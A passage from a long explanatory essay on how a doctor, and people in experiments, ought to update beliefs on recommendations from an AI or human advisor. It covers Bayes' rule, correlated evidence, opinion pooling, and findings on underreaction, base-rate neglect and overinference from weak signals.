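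expected accuracy = (α + s) / (α + β + s + f)

This follows from Bayes' rule. Under the beta distribution, the initial weight on each possible accuracy a is proportional to a^(α−1)(1 − a)^(β−1). An advisor with accuracy a produces a particular sequence of s correct answers and f mistakes with probability a^s(1 − a)^f. Multiplying the two adds s to the first exponent and f to the second.

Suppose the doctor starts with counts of eight correct recommendations and two mistaken ones, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.80. She then follows up ten patients and finds that the advisor was right about six. Her estimate falls to 14/20, or 0.70. If she had started with counts of 80 and 20, as she might after reading a trial report, the same ten patients would have lowered her estimate only to 86/110, or 0.78.

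With the smaller starting numbers, one correct recommendation would raise her estimate of the advisor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82, while one mistake would instead lower it to 0.73. A mistake moves her estimate four times as far because she expected four correct recommendations for every mistake. So it is not in itself irrational to lose more trust after an error than one gains after a success, and with a good advisor she should.

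She also needs to follow up patients whatever the advisor said. If she ordered a biopsy only when the program named something unexpected, such as D, she would conclude that it was much worse than it is, because an advisor that is 80% accurate is right only 39% of the time when it names D.

### How people learn an advisor's accuracy

Some experimenters tell participants how accurate the advisor is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) disclosed an AI's accuracy to only some participants. More often, people have to work out an advisor's accuracy from experience.

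*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports how 240 American adults updated their estimates of a simulated AI's accuracy over 7,200 trials. Each person did ten trials of each of three tasks, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. After each trial, people saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Before each task, they had also said how they would change their estimate if the AI's first answer were right, and if it were wrong. The researchers used these replies to work out how many imaginary cases each person's starting estimate was based on, and so how far the beta-binomial model would move that estimate.

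People moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as they should have according to the model (0.47 to 0.49 with other ways of handling inconsistent replies). At 0.52, the doctor who should go from 0.80 to 0.73 after a mistake would stop at about 0.76. The benchmark came from people's own predictions, so they changed their minds about half as much as those predictions implied. Random error in the predictions may explain part of the gap, because it makes people seem less responsive to the benchmark than they are.

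Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher than another person's began the next task three to four points higher. The researchers count this as an error because the AI's accuracies on the three tasks were unrelated, which seems a little harsh. The carryover is easier to defend than the slow updating within a task, because participants did not know the accuracies were unrelated and could reasonably expect a program that is good at one thing to be fairly good at others.

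People can also be wrong about what an advisor's performance on one question implies about its performance on others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, had 911 people predict how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics questions, while another 222 made predictions about a randomly chosen person. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard humans found them. People guessed 80% on average, but they expected ChatGPT to do much better on questions that were easy for humans, so their predictions for individual questions were almost useless. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one. This makes sense for a human student, but for that version of ChatGPT, failing an easy question was no more informative than failing a hard one.

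*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested whether people judge an advisor by its agreement with their priors when they have no other evidence of its accuracy. The 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, with six or seven green balls and the rest blue. A computerised advisor was equally likely to be perfect or to be right only half the time, much as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. With seven green balls, a participant who hears "green" should raise the probability that the advisor is perfect from 0.50 to 0.58, and one who hears "blue" should lower it to 0.38.

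The 99 participants who were asked about this barely distinguished the two. With seven green balls, their average trust was 4.8 points higher after "green" than after "blue", whereas Bayes' rule requires a difference of about 21 points. With six green balls, there was no clear difference. About half never changed their estimate, and more than a tenth changed it in the wrong direction. They earned nothing for accurate estimates of trust, so some may not have tried hard.

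But their purchases, which did cost them money, show the same thing. In a second round with the same advisor, participants could buy another recommendation. With one advisor and seven green balls, the advice was worth its price only if the first recommendation had been "green", but people bought it equally often after either colour. They used the advice when guessing the ball, and followed "green" more often than "blue", so they were combining it with the prior sensibly enough. But they didn't use the prior to judge the advisor's accuracy.

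This counts against the idea that people prefer advisors who confirm their priors, at least in tasks with coloured balls. The result may be different when people care about being right. Bregolin and colleagues cite a trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched their own view of how to invest. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also examines how a message affects trust in its source. Merdes and colleagues take its results as evidence that ordinary people judge a source by whether they find its claims believable.

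With more practice, people can learn a lot about an advisor's accuracy just from whether the advisor agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*) asked 46 volunteers which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots. The volunteers then heard from one of four virtual advisors and could revise their answers. Half of the volunteers never learned whether they had been right, but they too came to value the more accurate advisors.

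How often an advisor agrees with you is a rather blunt guide to the advisor's accuracy. The difficulty of the task kept the volunteers' accuracy at about 71%. Someone with that accuracy will agree with an independent 80% advisor 62% of the time and with a 60% advisor 54% of the time, so a 20-point gap in accuracy produces a gap of only about eight points in agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people tell advisors apart better by giving more weight to agreement when they are confident. Anyone who disagrees with an answer you are sure of is probably wrong, but you learn very little about an advisor from disagreement when you were guessing.

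This works as long as the two make their mistakes independently. In two further experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung removed that independence, and the volunteers' trust became distorted when they had no feedback. An advisor who tends to make the same mistakes as you will agree with you even when you are wrong, and without feedback you will take that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

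## What if the advisor relied on evidence the doctor already has?

Two people who look at the same evidence will often make the same mistake. Suppose the doctor gives A a probability of 0.60 largely because of an X-ray, and her advisor is a program that reads only that X-ray. If she and the program read X-rays the same way, she already knows that it will name A. The simple formula, with L at 12, would still raise A from 0.60 to 0.95. She should stay at 0.60, because the program adds nothing to the X-ray she has already used, and raising the probability would be double-counting it.

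The formula fails because L compares how often the advisor names a diagnosis among all the patients who have it and among all the patients who have a rival. The doctor's patient belongs to a narrower group, the patients whose X-ray looks like this one. If E stands for all the evidence behind her prior, the likelihood ratio she needs for B against A after a recommendation of B is

P(names B | B, E) / P(names B | A, E)

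This ratio replaces L. If the recommendation is conditionally independent of her evidence, E changes neither probability and the ratio is 12, as before. For the program that only repeats the X-ray, both probabilities of naming A are 1, so her odds don't change.

Most advisors share only some of the doctor's evidence. Suppose the program has the same X-ray as the doctor, plus a blood test that she hasn't seen. Among patients whose X-ray looks like A, it names A for 95% of those who have A and 50% of those who have B. A recommendation of A then favours A over B by only 1.9 to 1. If it names B for 2% of those who have A and 40% of those who have B, a recommendation of B favours B over A by 20 to 1. This is more than 12 to 1 because the blood test must have been striking enough to outweigh the X-ray. When evidence overlaps, agreement usually deserves less weight than the advisor's accuracy suggests,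 and disagreement deserves more. In one large experiment, radiologists working with an AI did not make this adjustment.

### A recommendation of B that should lower B

Ignoring the overlap can even move the doctor's belief in the wrong direction. Suppose the program names B only when the X-ray shows a shadow and the blood test is negative. It names D when there is a shadow and the test is positive, and A or C when there is no shadow. Among patients with the same disease, the shadow and the blood test result are independent, so we can multiply their frequencies.

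| True diagnosis | X-ray shows a shadow | Blood test is negative | Program names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| B | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| C | 6.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| D | 87% | 7.7% | 6.7% |

The doctor has already seen the shadow, and her priors include it. She therefore learns from the recommendation only that the blood test was negative, which is slightly less common with B than with A. Multiplying her priors by the third column gives 0.60 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.004 for D. B's share of the total is 0.23, so she should lower her probability for B slightly, from 0.25, even though the program recommended it. The simple formula would raise B to 0.80, because the last column has the same figures as for the original advisor.

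She gets the same answer if she starts from what she believed before the X-ray. To recover those beliefs, she divides each diagnosis's prior by how often the shadow appears with that diagnosis, then rescales, which puts B at 2.4%. The recommendation then gives her new information about both the shadow and the blood test, so 12 is the right value for L, and B rises to 23%.

A doctor who knows what her advisor looked at can therefore leave the shared evidence out of her prior and use the advisor's ordinary accuracy. This gives the exact answer here because the program never names B without a shadow. Usually she would lose any detail in the X-ray that the recommendation doesn't reflect, but she would avoid counting the rest twice. She could instead keep the X-ray in her prior and look up how often the program named B for past patients with the same kind of X-ray, if there are enough of them.

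### Two advisors

The same question arises when the doctor asks for a second opinion. After one advisor names B, B has a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. If a second, independent advisor with the same accuracy also names B, the odds rise to 48 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the second advisor copied the first, B should stay at 0.80.

Even a small chance that the second advisor copied the first greatly weakens his agreement as evidence. If that chance is one in ten, he would name B with probability 0.82 if B is true and 0.16 if a rival is true. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 5 instead of 12, and the probability of B rises to 0.95. With an even chance that he copied, the ratio is 1.7 and the probability of B rises only to 0.87.

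Two advisors can also share evidence without copying each other. Suppose an X-ray points to the true disease 90% of the time, and two radiologists independently read it correctly about 88% of the time. If mistakes at both stages are spread evenly across the other diagnoses, each radiologist has an overall accuracy of 0.80. For a doctor who hasn't seen the X-ray, the first radiologist's recommendation of B raises the probability of B to 0.80. If the second agrees, it rises to just under 0.90, because the first is now unlikely to have misread the X-ray. But it can't go above 0.90 however many radiologists agree, since the X-ray may point to the wrong disease.

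If two independent advisors disagree, one naming A and the other B, their advice cancels out between those two diagnoses, so A is still 2.4 times as probable as B. But A and B both become more probable relative to C and D, so A rises to 0.70 and B to 0.29, while C and D together fall to little more than 0.01.

Laplace worked through both agreement and disagreement in his treatise. If two independent witnesses with veracities v and w announce the same number from an urn of K numbers, the probability that it came out is

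vw / [vw + (1 − v)(1 − w)/(K − 1)]

For veracities of 9/10 and 7/10, this probability is 2079/2080 with a hundred numbers and 21/22 with two. The longer list again makes the evidence stronger, as long as the liars choose their numbers separately.

Laplace adds that the probability falls a great deal if witnesses who mean to deceive could hear one another. Suppose each still decides independently whether to lie, but when both lie, the second repeats the first one's number. The division by K − 1 then drops out of his formula, and the probability that both are telling the truth is 21/22, even with a hundred numbers. The chance that both are lying rises from 1 in 2,080 to 1 in 22.

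If the two witnesses announce different numbers out of a hundred, the more truthful one is right with probability 0.73, the other is right with probability 0.19, and both are wrong with probability 0.08. For a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally probable and the witnesses are equally truthful, Laplace shows that only the difference in the number of witnesses on each side matters, so five witnesses against three are worth the same as two against none. This holds only if the witnesses are independent.

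### Advisors who report a probability

Philosophers have mostly studied a different case, in which the advisor gives a probability instead of just naming a diagnosis. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways of deferring completely to such an advisor. One is to treat her as an "expert" and adopt her probability, so if his weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, he does too. This makes sense only if she has all his relevant information and judges it well.

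Suppose a man has secretly been seeding the clouds, and his advisor, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. He should treat her as a "guru" and adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, if P′ is the advisor's probabilities and X is the information she lacks, his probability for a claim H should be P′(H | X). Similarly, a doctor who has a blood result that a specialist hasn't seen should use the probability the specialist would give B in light of that result, rather than the specialist's current 0.80.

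Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, since he would stop trusting even a good forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. He argues that you should give an advisor's opinion the same weight as your own if the advisor's judgement is as good as yours. He imagines that you and an equally good judge of horse races watch the same finish and disagree about the winner. If you could be 70% confident that you were right, the disagreement itself would be evidence that you are the better judge, which he finds absurd.

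Critics object that this would require people to give up most of their opinions on controversial subjects. Some hold that whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep their view. That may be true, but it is little help to a doctor who disagrees with an equally good colleague about an X-ray, because she doesn't know which of them has misread it.

When the two people have different evidence, splitting the difference can be clearly wrong. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, take an example from David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage, allowing for the chance that she has miscalculated, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging would lower her confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague's calculation supports hers. They propose multiplying instead, a rule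 they call Upco (for "updating on the credences of others"). If the doctor gives diagnosis j probability p_j and the advisor gives it q_j, her new probability is

p_j q_j / [sum over every diagnosis k of p_k q_k]

For the dosage, this gives 99.9%. Multiplying also gives the same result whatever order she hears from several people in, whereas the result of averaging with one person at a time depends on the order. If she starts at 0.3 and averages first with someone at 0.5 and then with someone at 0.8, she ends at 0.6. In the reverse order, she ends at 0.525.

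Upco and Elga's two kinds of deference all require a probability from the advisor. If the advisor only recommends a diagnosis, the doctor has to use the advisor's accuracy and pattern of errors instead. This method and Upco can give the same result when the errors are evenly spread. For example, if an advisor reports 0.80 for B and 0.067 for each of the other diagnoses, Upco gives the doctor a probability of 0.80 for B, as does Bayes' rule after a bare recommendation of B. But Easwaran and colleagues warn that someone's degree of belief is not in general the same as their reliability. A program that is right 80% of the time overall may give its diagnosis a probability near 1 for one patient and close to chance for the next.

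Multiplying also assumes that the doctor and the advisor have independent evidence. According to *Updating on the evidence of others*, Franz Dietrich showed in 2010 that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Any evidence you share is then counted twice. Suppose the advisor started from the doctor's priors, added a new test, and reports 0.16 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.027 for C and 0.013 for D. The advisor has used everything the doctor knows, so she should treat it as an expert and adopt its 0.80 for B. Upco would give her only 0.67 for B, because it counts the high prior for A twice. Easwaran and colleagues offer a modified rule for people who share background knowledge.

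### How people combine two sources

A shared prior also explains a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, put to students in New York and East Anglia. One per cent of newborns have a genetic trait. The trait is present in 70% of those who test positive on test A and in 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are conditionally independent. How likely is a baby who tests positive on both to have the trait?

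The combined probability is 98.3%. Each percentage already includes the 1% prior, so we multiply the two odds and divide by the prior odds to avoid counting the prior twice. That gives 7/3 × 1/4 × 99, or about 58 to 1. Even the test with the 20% figure is substantial evidence, because raising the probability from 1% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of nearly 25.

The survey version described the trait's frequency only as "a very small proportion", so Piccione and Rubinstein counted any answer of at least 91% as correct. Of 93 students, 3% gave such an answer. About 20% averaged the two figures, 14% multiplied them to get 14%, and another 14% gave the higher one. Only a fifth gave an answer above 70%, although a second positive result must make the trait more likely.

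When the base rate was 20%, test B was uninformative, so the right answer was 70%. Only 17% of the students gave it, and some of them may have simply picked the higher figure. The students earned nothing for correct answers, and the question describes tests by predictive value, which makes the shared prior easy to overlook. The same mistake would matter to a doctor who knows that a recommendation of D is right 39% of the time. If two independent advisors recommend D, averaging gives her 39%, but the correct probability is 88%.

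People do better when they know how accurate each source is and the prior is even. Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, ran online experiments with 1,202 Americans, who judged whether a project was a success or a failure. In most versions the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and participants received two independent signals of different accuracy. The table shows the average probability they gave to the outcome favoured by the less accurate signal when the signals conflicted.

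| | 85% signal against 80% signal | 95% signal against 85% signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 41% | 23% |
| Both signals at once | 42% | 33% |
| More accurate signal first | 61% | 64% |
| Less accurate signal first | 32% | 25% |

When people saw both signals at once, their average answer for the first pair was almost exactly right, but a shortcut that ignores Bayes' rule also comes close for this pair. Subtracting the five-point gap in accuracy from 50% gives 45%, and the correct answer is 41%. For the second pair, the same shortcut gives 40%, but the correct answer is 23%. A 95% signal has a likelihood ratio of 19 and an 85% signal has one of less than 6, so the ten-point gap understates the difference between them. Agranov and Reshidi found that people's answers lay roughly midway between this shortcut and Bayes' rule.

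The order of the signals should make no difference, but participants gave too much weight to whichever came last. When the less accurate signal came second, they sided with it on average, even though the screen still showed the first one. The 25% in the bottom row is nearly correct, but this seems to be because two errors cancelled. People gave the 95% signal too little weight when they saw both signals at once and extra weight when it came last. When the first source was a stated prior, the averages were about the same as with the more accurate signal first. The doctor is in this position because she hears the recommendation after forming her own view. Most participants gave exactly the right probability after the first signal, so they could interpret a single signal correctly.

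The sources in these experiments were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested how people respond when sources overlap. Participants estimated an unknown number from several reports. In one task, four computers produced the independent estimates 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. One group saw these four numbers. The other saw 810 and three reports, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, each the average of 810 and one of the remaining estimates. Anyone who knows this can recover the original estimates by doubling each average and subtracting 810. Treating the reports as independent gives about 442, because 810 is included in all four. The median answer was 75 in the first group and 208.5 in the second.

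Enke and Zimmermann scored people on a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). In their main experiment, the median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among 47 who saw independent ones. Tripling the rewards made almost no difference, and people did not improve over ten tasks. People differed widely, with some correcting for the overlap almost perfectly and many ignoring it altogether.

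People don't neglect correlation in every setting. In an experiment in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), participants valued a lottery after watching draws from it and from another lottery, knowing whether the two were related. Their valuations showed no sign of the neglect that would come from judging the lottery by its resemblance to past cases, but did not fit Bayes' rule when the lotteries were negatively correlated.

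*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* concludes that most participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments had the skills to find the right answer but neglected the overlap because they approached the problem in the wrong way. In a simpler version of the task, the median person allowed fully for the overlap. Drawing participants' attention to the original independent estimates also had a large effect. A list of the evidence behind a program's recommendation might help a doctor in the same way, by showing her which parts she has already used.

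## How do people update between two hypotheses when the accuracy is stated?

Even people who have the skill to handle overlapping evidence make mistakes with it. Most experiments on updating use a much simpler problem, with two hypotheses and one source of evidence, and the experimenter states both the prior and the source's accuracy.

The usual version uses two bags of coloured balls. For example, the red bag has 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, and the blue bag has the reverse. The experimenter secretly picks a bag, for instance by rolling a die, then draws a ball and shows its colour. The participant reports the probability that it came from the red bag. The die sets the prior and the mix of colours sets the accuracy, so a red ball is like a recommendation of the red bag from an advisor who is right 80% of the time. There is only one wrong bag to name, so L is 0.80/0.20, or 4. If the red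 bag had a prior of 1/3, its odds rise from 1:2 to 4:2, and the correct answer is 4/6, or 0.67.

Economists usually pay participants so that an honest answer is the most profitable. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) explains a rule that Charles Holt and Angela Smith used in 2009. The participant reports a probability r that the red bag was used, and a computer picks a random number x between 0 and 1. When x is below r, she wins a prize if the red bag was used. Otherwise she wins the prize with probability x. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.70 but reports 0.90, and x is 0.80. She then thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given her an 80% chance.

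If her true belief is q and she reports r, her chance of winning is (1 − r²)/2 + rq, which is highest when r equals q. In this example, she has a 74.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 72.5% chance if she exaggerates, so an error of 20 points lowers her chance by only 2 points. The rule is also hard to follow, as Holt later acknowledged, so he and Smith told participants that honest answers paid best.

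### Measuring the weight on the evidence and the prior

In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a model that separates two ways of getting the answer wrong:

posterior odds = L^b × (prior odds)^d

The exponent b is the weight on the recommendation and d is the weight on the prior. Both equal 1 under Bayes' rule. If b is below 1, the person treats the recommendation as weaker evidence than it is, and if b is 0 she ignores it. If d is below 1, she neglects the base rate, and if d is 0 she treats the hypotheses as equally likely before the recommendation.

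One answer can't reveal both weights, since many combinations of b and d lead to the same number. But taking logarithms turns the model into a sum:

log(posterior odds) = b × log L + d × log(prior odds)

A researcher who varies the prior and the accuracy over many rounds can therefore estimate b and d with an ordinary regression.

We can extend the model to the doctor's four diagnoses by applying it to the odds between each pair. She raises every prior to the power d, multiplies the result for the named diagnosis by L^b, and rescales the four numbers to add up to 1. The table gives the probability of whichever diagnosis the 80% advisor names.

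| Weights | A, if named | B, if named | C, if named | D, if named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, d = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| b = 0.5, d = 1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| b = 1, d = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| b = 0.5, d = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Halving b makes the likelihood ratio of 12 act like one of 3.5, so a recommendation of B leaves her barely more confident in B than in the other three together. Halving d hardly matters for B, but it takes D to 0.63, so she thinks the patient probably has D when he probably doesn't. If d fell to 0, she would give every named diagnosis 0.80, which is the mistake of taking the advisor's accuracy for the posterior. (Comparing D with the other three as a single group would give 0.73 instead of 0.63. When d isn't 1, the model's answer depends on how one groups the diagnoses.)

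### Underreaction

The psychologist Ward Edwards described the best-known example in 1968. One bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the reds, and the remaining four reds give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. Most people answer between 0.70 and 0.80. In Grether's model, those answers correspond to a b between about 0.25 and 0.4.

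Edwards called this conservatism. He and Lawrence Phillips had found it in three experiments in 1966. Whatever the prior, people usually revised their probabilities too little as they saw more chips. The shortfall was smaller when the two bags were more alike, which made each chip less informative.

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviews three explanations for underreaction. People may misjudge how likely each bag is to produce such a sample, judge this correctly but give it too little weight, or dislike giving answers close to 0 or 1. The first explanation is plausible for a sample of 12 chips, since few people know how often a mostly blue bag yields eight reds. It is much less plausible for a single ball, because the probability of drawing a color is just the proportion of balls in the bag that are that color.

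Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) describe the same behaviour differently. They model a person who misses some signals and misreads some of those that contradict her prior. Their participants acted as if they missed 28% of the signals and misread 19% of the contradictory ones. A doctor like this would sometimes act as if she had never heard the advisor name B, and sometimes take it as support for A.

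Underreaction could also be a sensible response to doubt about the source, as in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. A doctor who thinks there is a 30% chance that the program is guessing should use a likelihood ratio of 5.2 instead of 12. Anyone who calculated her b from the advertised accuracy would get 0.66.

According to the model, researchers could detect distrust by making a signal ten times rarer under both hypotheses. This should not change the posterior of someone who completely trusts the description, because she uses only the ratio between the signal's two probabilities. It can change the posterior of someone with doubts, because a signal that should almost never appear is a reason to suspect that the description is wrong. A participant who watches the experimenter draw a ball has less reason for doubt than a doctor who reads a company's advertisement for its software.

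### Base-rate neglect

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found what looks like the opposite error. In their cab problem, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the taxi was Blue, and a court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in similar conditions. Participants are asked for the probability that the taxi was Blue.

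The witness has the same accuracy as the doctor's advisor. The probability that the taxi is Blue and he calls it Blue is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the probability that it is Green and he calls it Blue is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. Given that he called it Blue, the probability that it was Blue is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%, so it was more likely Green. The most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, as if the proportions of taxis didn't matter.

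People used the prior more when it seemed connected to the accident. In another version, the two companies had the same number of taxis, but Green taxis caused 85% of the accidents. The calculation is the same, but the typical answer fell to about 60%, perhaps because people pictured Green drivers as careless.

So people seem to give new evidence too little weight in the bag problem and too much in the cab problem. Benjamin concludes from his review of the experiments that they underweight both the evidence and the prior, which can produce both results. When both bags are equally likely, the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so base-rate neglect has no effect and only underreaction shows up. In the cab problem, the prior points strongly against the evidence, so neglecting the prior raises the answer by more than underreaction lowers it.

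A person with a b of 0.8 and a d of 0.5 would make both mistakes. If she saw a red ball drawn from one of two equally likely bags, and the colour indicated the bag with an accuracy of 0.80, she would answer 75% instead of 80%. In the cab problem she would answer 56% instead of 41%. If b and d are equal and below 1, every answer moves towards 50%, so it is too low when the correct answer is above 50% and too high when it is below.

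The size of someone's update is therefore a poor guide to how she treats the evidence. The doctor in the third row of the table uses the recommendation exactly as she should, but she still raises the probability of D too much because she only partly accounts for how rare D is.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Benjamin describes underreaction as by far the more common error, but the experiments he reviewed left out weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that in the 21 papers he covered on the kind of problem they study, when people received only one signal, its accuracy was always at least 0.60. Their own experiment included accuracies as low as 0.505.

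In March 2021, 500 people recruited online each played 12 rounds with two decks of cards, one green and one purple. In each round, the computer chose one of the decks with equal probability and showed one card from it. The participant then gave the probability that it had chosen each deck. In about two-thirds of the rounds, the share of spades in one deck equaled the share of diamonds in the other, and the main results come from these rounds. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards. For example, a participant might learn that 202 of the 337 cards in one deck were diamonds. Augenblick and colleagues chose these awkward numbers partly to make the answers harder to calculate. Five randomly chosen participants could win $100 instead of $10, and better answers improved their chances.

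Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but their answers depended too little on how strong the evidence was. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative as they were. They overreacted when the accuracy was below 0.64 and underreacted when it was higher.

Their explanation is that people know which way to update but aren't sure how far. Let S = log L be the strength of the evidence. A person makes a rough estimate of S that is right on average. She knows it is rough, so she shifts it towards the strength she would expect such evidence to have. If she had no idea how strong a card was, she would update by the same middling amount every time, which is too much for weak cards and too little for strong ones.

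When the strengths and the errors both follow log-normal distributions, the average perceived strength is

perceived strength = k × S^β

Here β is the variance of log S divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors in estimating log S. It would be 1 for someone who judged strength perfectly and 0 for someone who couldn't judge it at all. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.76 and k at 0.88. The curve implies these answers when the two decks are equally likely, so the correct answer is the accuracy.

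| Accuracy | Answer implied by the curve | Weight on the evidence (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

So b falls as the evidence gets stronger, and isn't fixed for a person or for people in general. The doctor's advisor provides strong evidence by this standard. If the same curve held for four diagnoses, the doctor would treat the advisor's L of 12 as about 5.8 and give B a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.80.

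The model predicts a larger effect in people whose estimates are less precise, and several results fit this prediction. The effect was stronger in people whose weights varied more from question to question, in people who scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking, and in earlier rounds. It was also stronger when the two decks didn't mirror each other, which makes the calculation harder. In a follow-up, people who reported more uncertainty about their answers seemed to show a stronger effect, though that result was less clear than the others.

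When the decks mirrored each other, the correct answer was the accuracy itself, so participants didn't need Bayes' rule. They only had to work out that 202 out of 337 is about 60%, which may explain part of the effect. In Agranov and Reshidi's experiments, where the accuracies were round percentages, most people gave exactly the right answer after one signal. A doctor who reads "80%" on a screen can easily see the accuracy, but has difficulty knowing how much it should change her probabilities when the diagnoses aren't equally likely.

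The follow-up, with another 500 people in March 2024, comes closer to her situation. It used two, three or four decks, only one of them green, so the green deck had a prior of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. People again overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. Their average weight on the prior was 0.98, far from the near-total neglect in the cab problem. They clearly neglected the base rate when the cards were strong evidence, but not when the cards were weak evidence.

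Augenblick and colleagues also tried a task without stated probabilities, asking 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win at various points in a game. Fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to one in the fourth, when it is strong evidence. This suggests that difficult fractions aren't the only cause of the effect.

Betting and financial markets showed the same pattern. Nobody knows the correct probabilities there, so the researchers used the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, only as much as her uncertainty falls. A price that rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and returns to 0.50 has moved twice without anyone becoming more certain. In data on about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of stock-index options, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and information was weak. Near the end, they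 moved too little or about the right amount.

People who misjudge a signal's strength may also pay for the wrong advice. Augenblick and colleagues' 2023 draft describes another part of the card experiment, where participants could buy up to three signals before answering. They bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

### When the strength depends on several things

The accuracy at which overreaction turns into underreaction probably isn't 0.64 in every setting. In the card experiment, the strength of the evidence depended only on the mix of suits. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, study evidence whose strength depends on several features, some of which people pay more attention to than others. When people neglect one feature, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but neglecting more than one can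 make them overreact to both.

Slides that they presented in 2025, titled *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, show how this can happen. Participants saw a company's monthly profits and judged whether the company was good or bad. A good company earns more on average, but profits also carry over from month to month. If this carry-over, or persistence, is high, an unusually good month says little about the company, because much of any month's profit is left over from the month before. In a simplified form, the strength of the evidence is

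S = (1 − ρ) × surprise + (1 − ρ)²/2

where ρ is the persistence, from 0 to 1, and the surprise is how far profits exceed what a good company would have been expected to earn that month.

Bastianello and Imas estimate that participants ignored the persistence, acting as if it were always about 0.6, and noticed only about half of any change in the size of the surprise. When the true persistence is 0.9, one more unit of surprise should add 0.1 to the strength of the evidence, but to these participants it would seem to add 0.2, which is half of 1 − 0.6. They would therefore overreact more as the evidence became stronger, the reverse of what happened with the cards. When the persistence is 0.1, the same unit should add 0.9 but would still seem to add 0.2, so they would underreact.

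This complicates the earlier explanation but doesn't contradict it, because someone who notices only part of a change in each feature can still be too sensitive to the evidence as a whole. Participants responded more to persistence when Bastianello and Imas drew their attention to it, but less to the size of the surprise, as if they had limited attention to divide.

The strength of the doctor's recommendation, L, also depends on two things, the accuracy and the number of diagnoses. She usually sees the accuracy. If she attends to the accuracy but forgets the number of diagnoses, the bag experiments may not predict her mistakes well. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* predicts more overreaction in complex problems.

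### Judging a cause and predicting an outcome

People can also underreact or overreact to the same evidence depending on what they are asked. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) compared people's judgments about a hidden state with their forecasts of a future outcome that depends on it.

In the main experiment, which Fan and colleagues also describe in a 2024 discussion paper, 279 Americans saw one month's share-price growth for a company that was either good or bad. Growth averaged 100 for good companies and 0 for bad ones, with a lot of random variation. In one part, participants gave the probability that the company was good. In another, they predicted its growth in the next month from the same evidence. The two answers should be the same number, because a company with a 70% probability of being good has an expected growth of 0.70 × 100 + 0.30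 × 0, or 70.

| | Judging the company | Forecasting its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that underreacted | 61% | 40% |
| Answers close to correct | 15% | 6% |
| Answers that overreacted | 24% | 54% |
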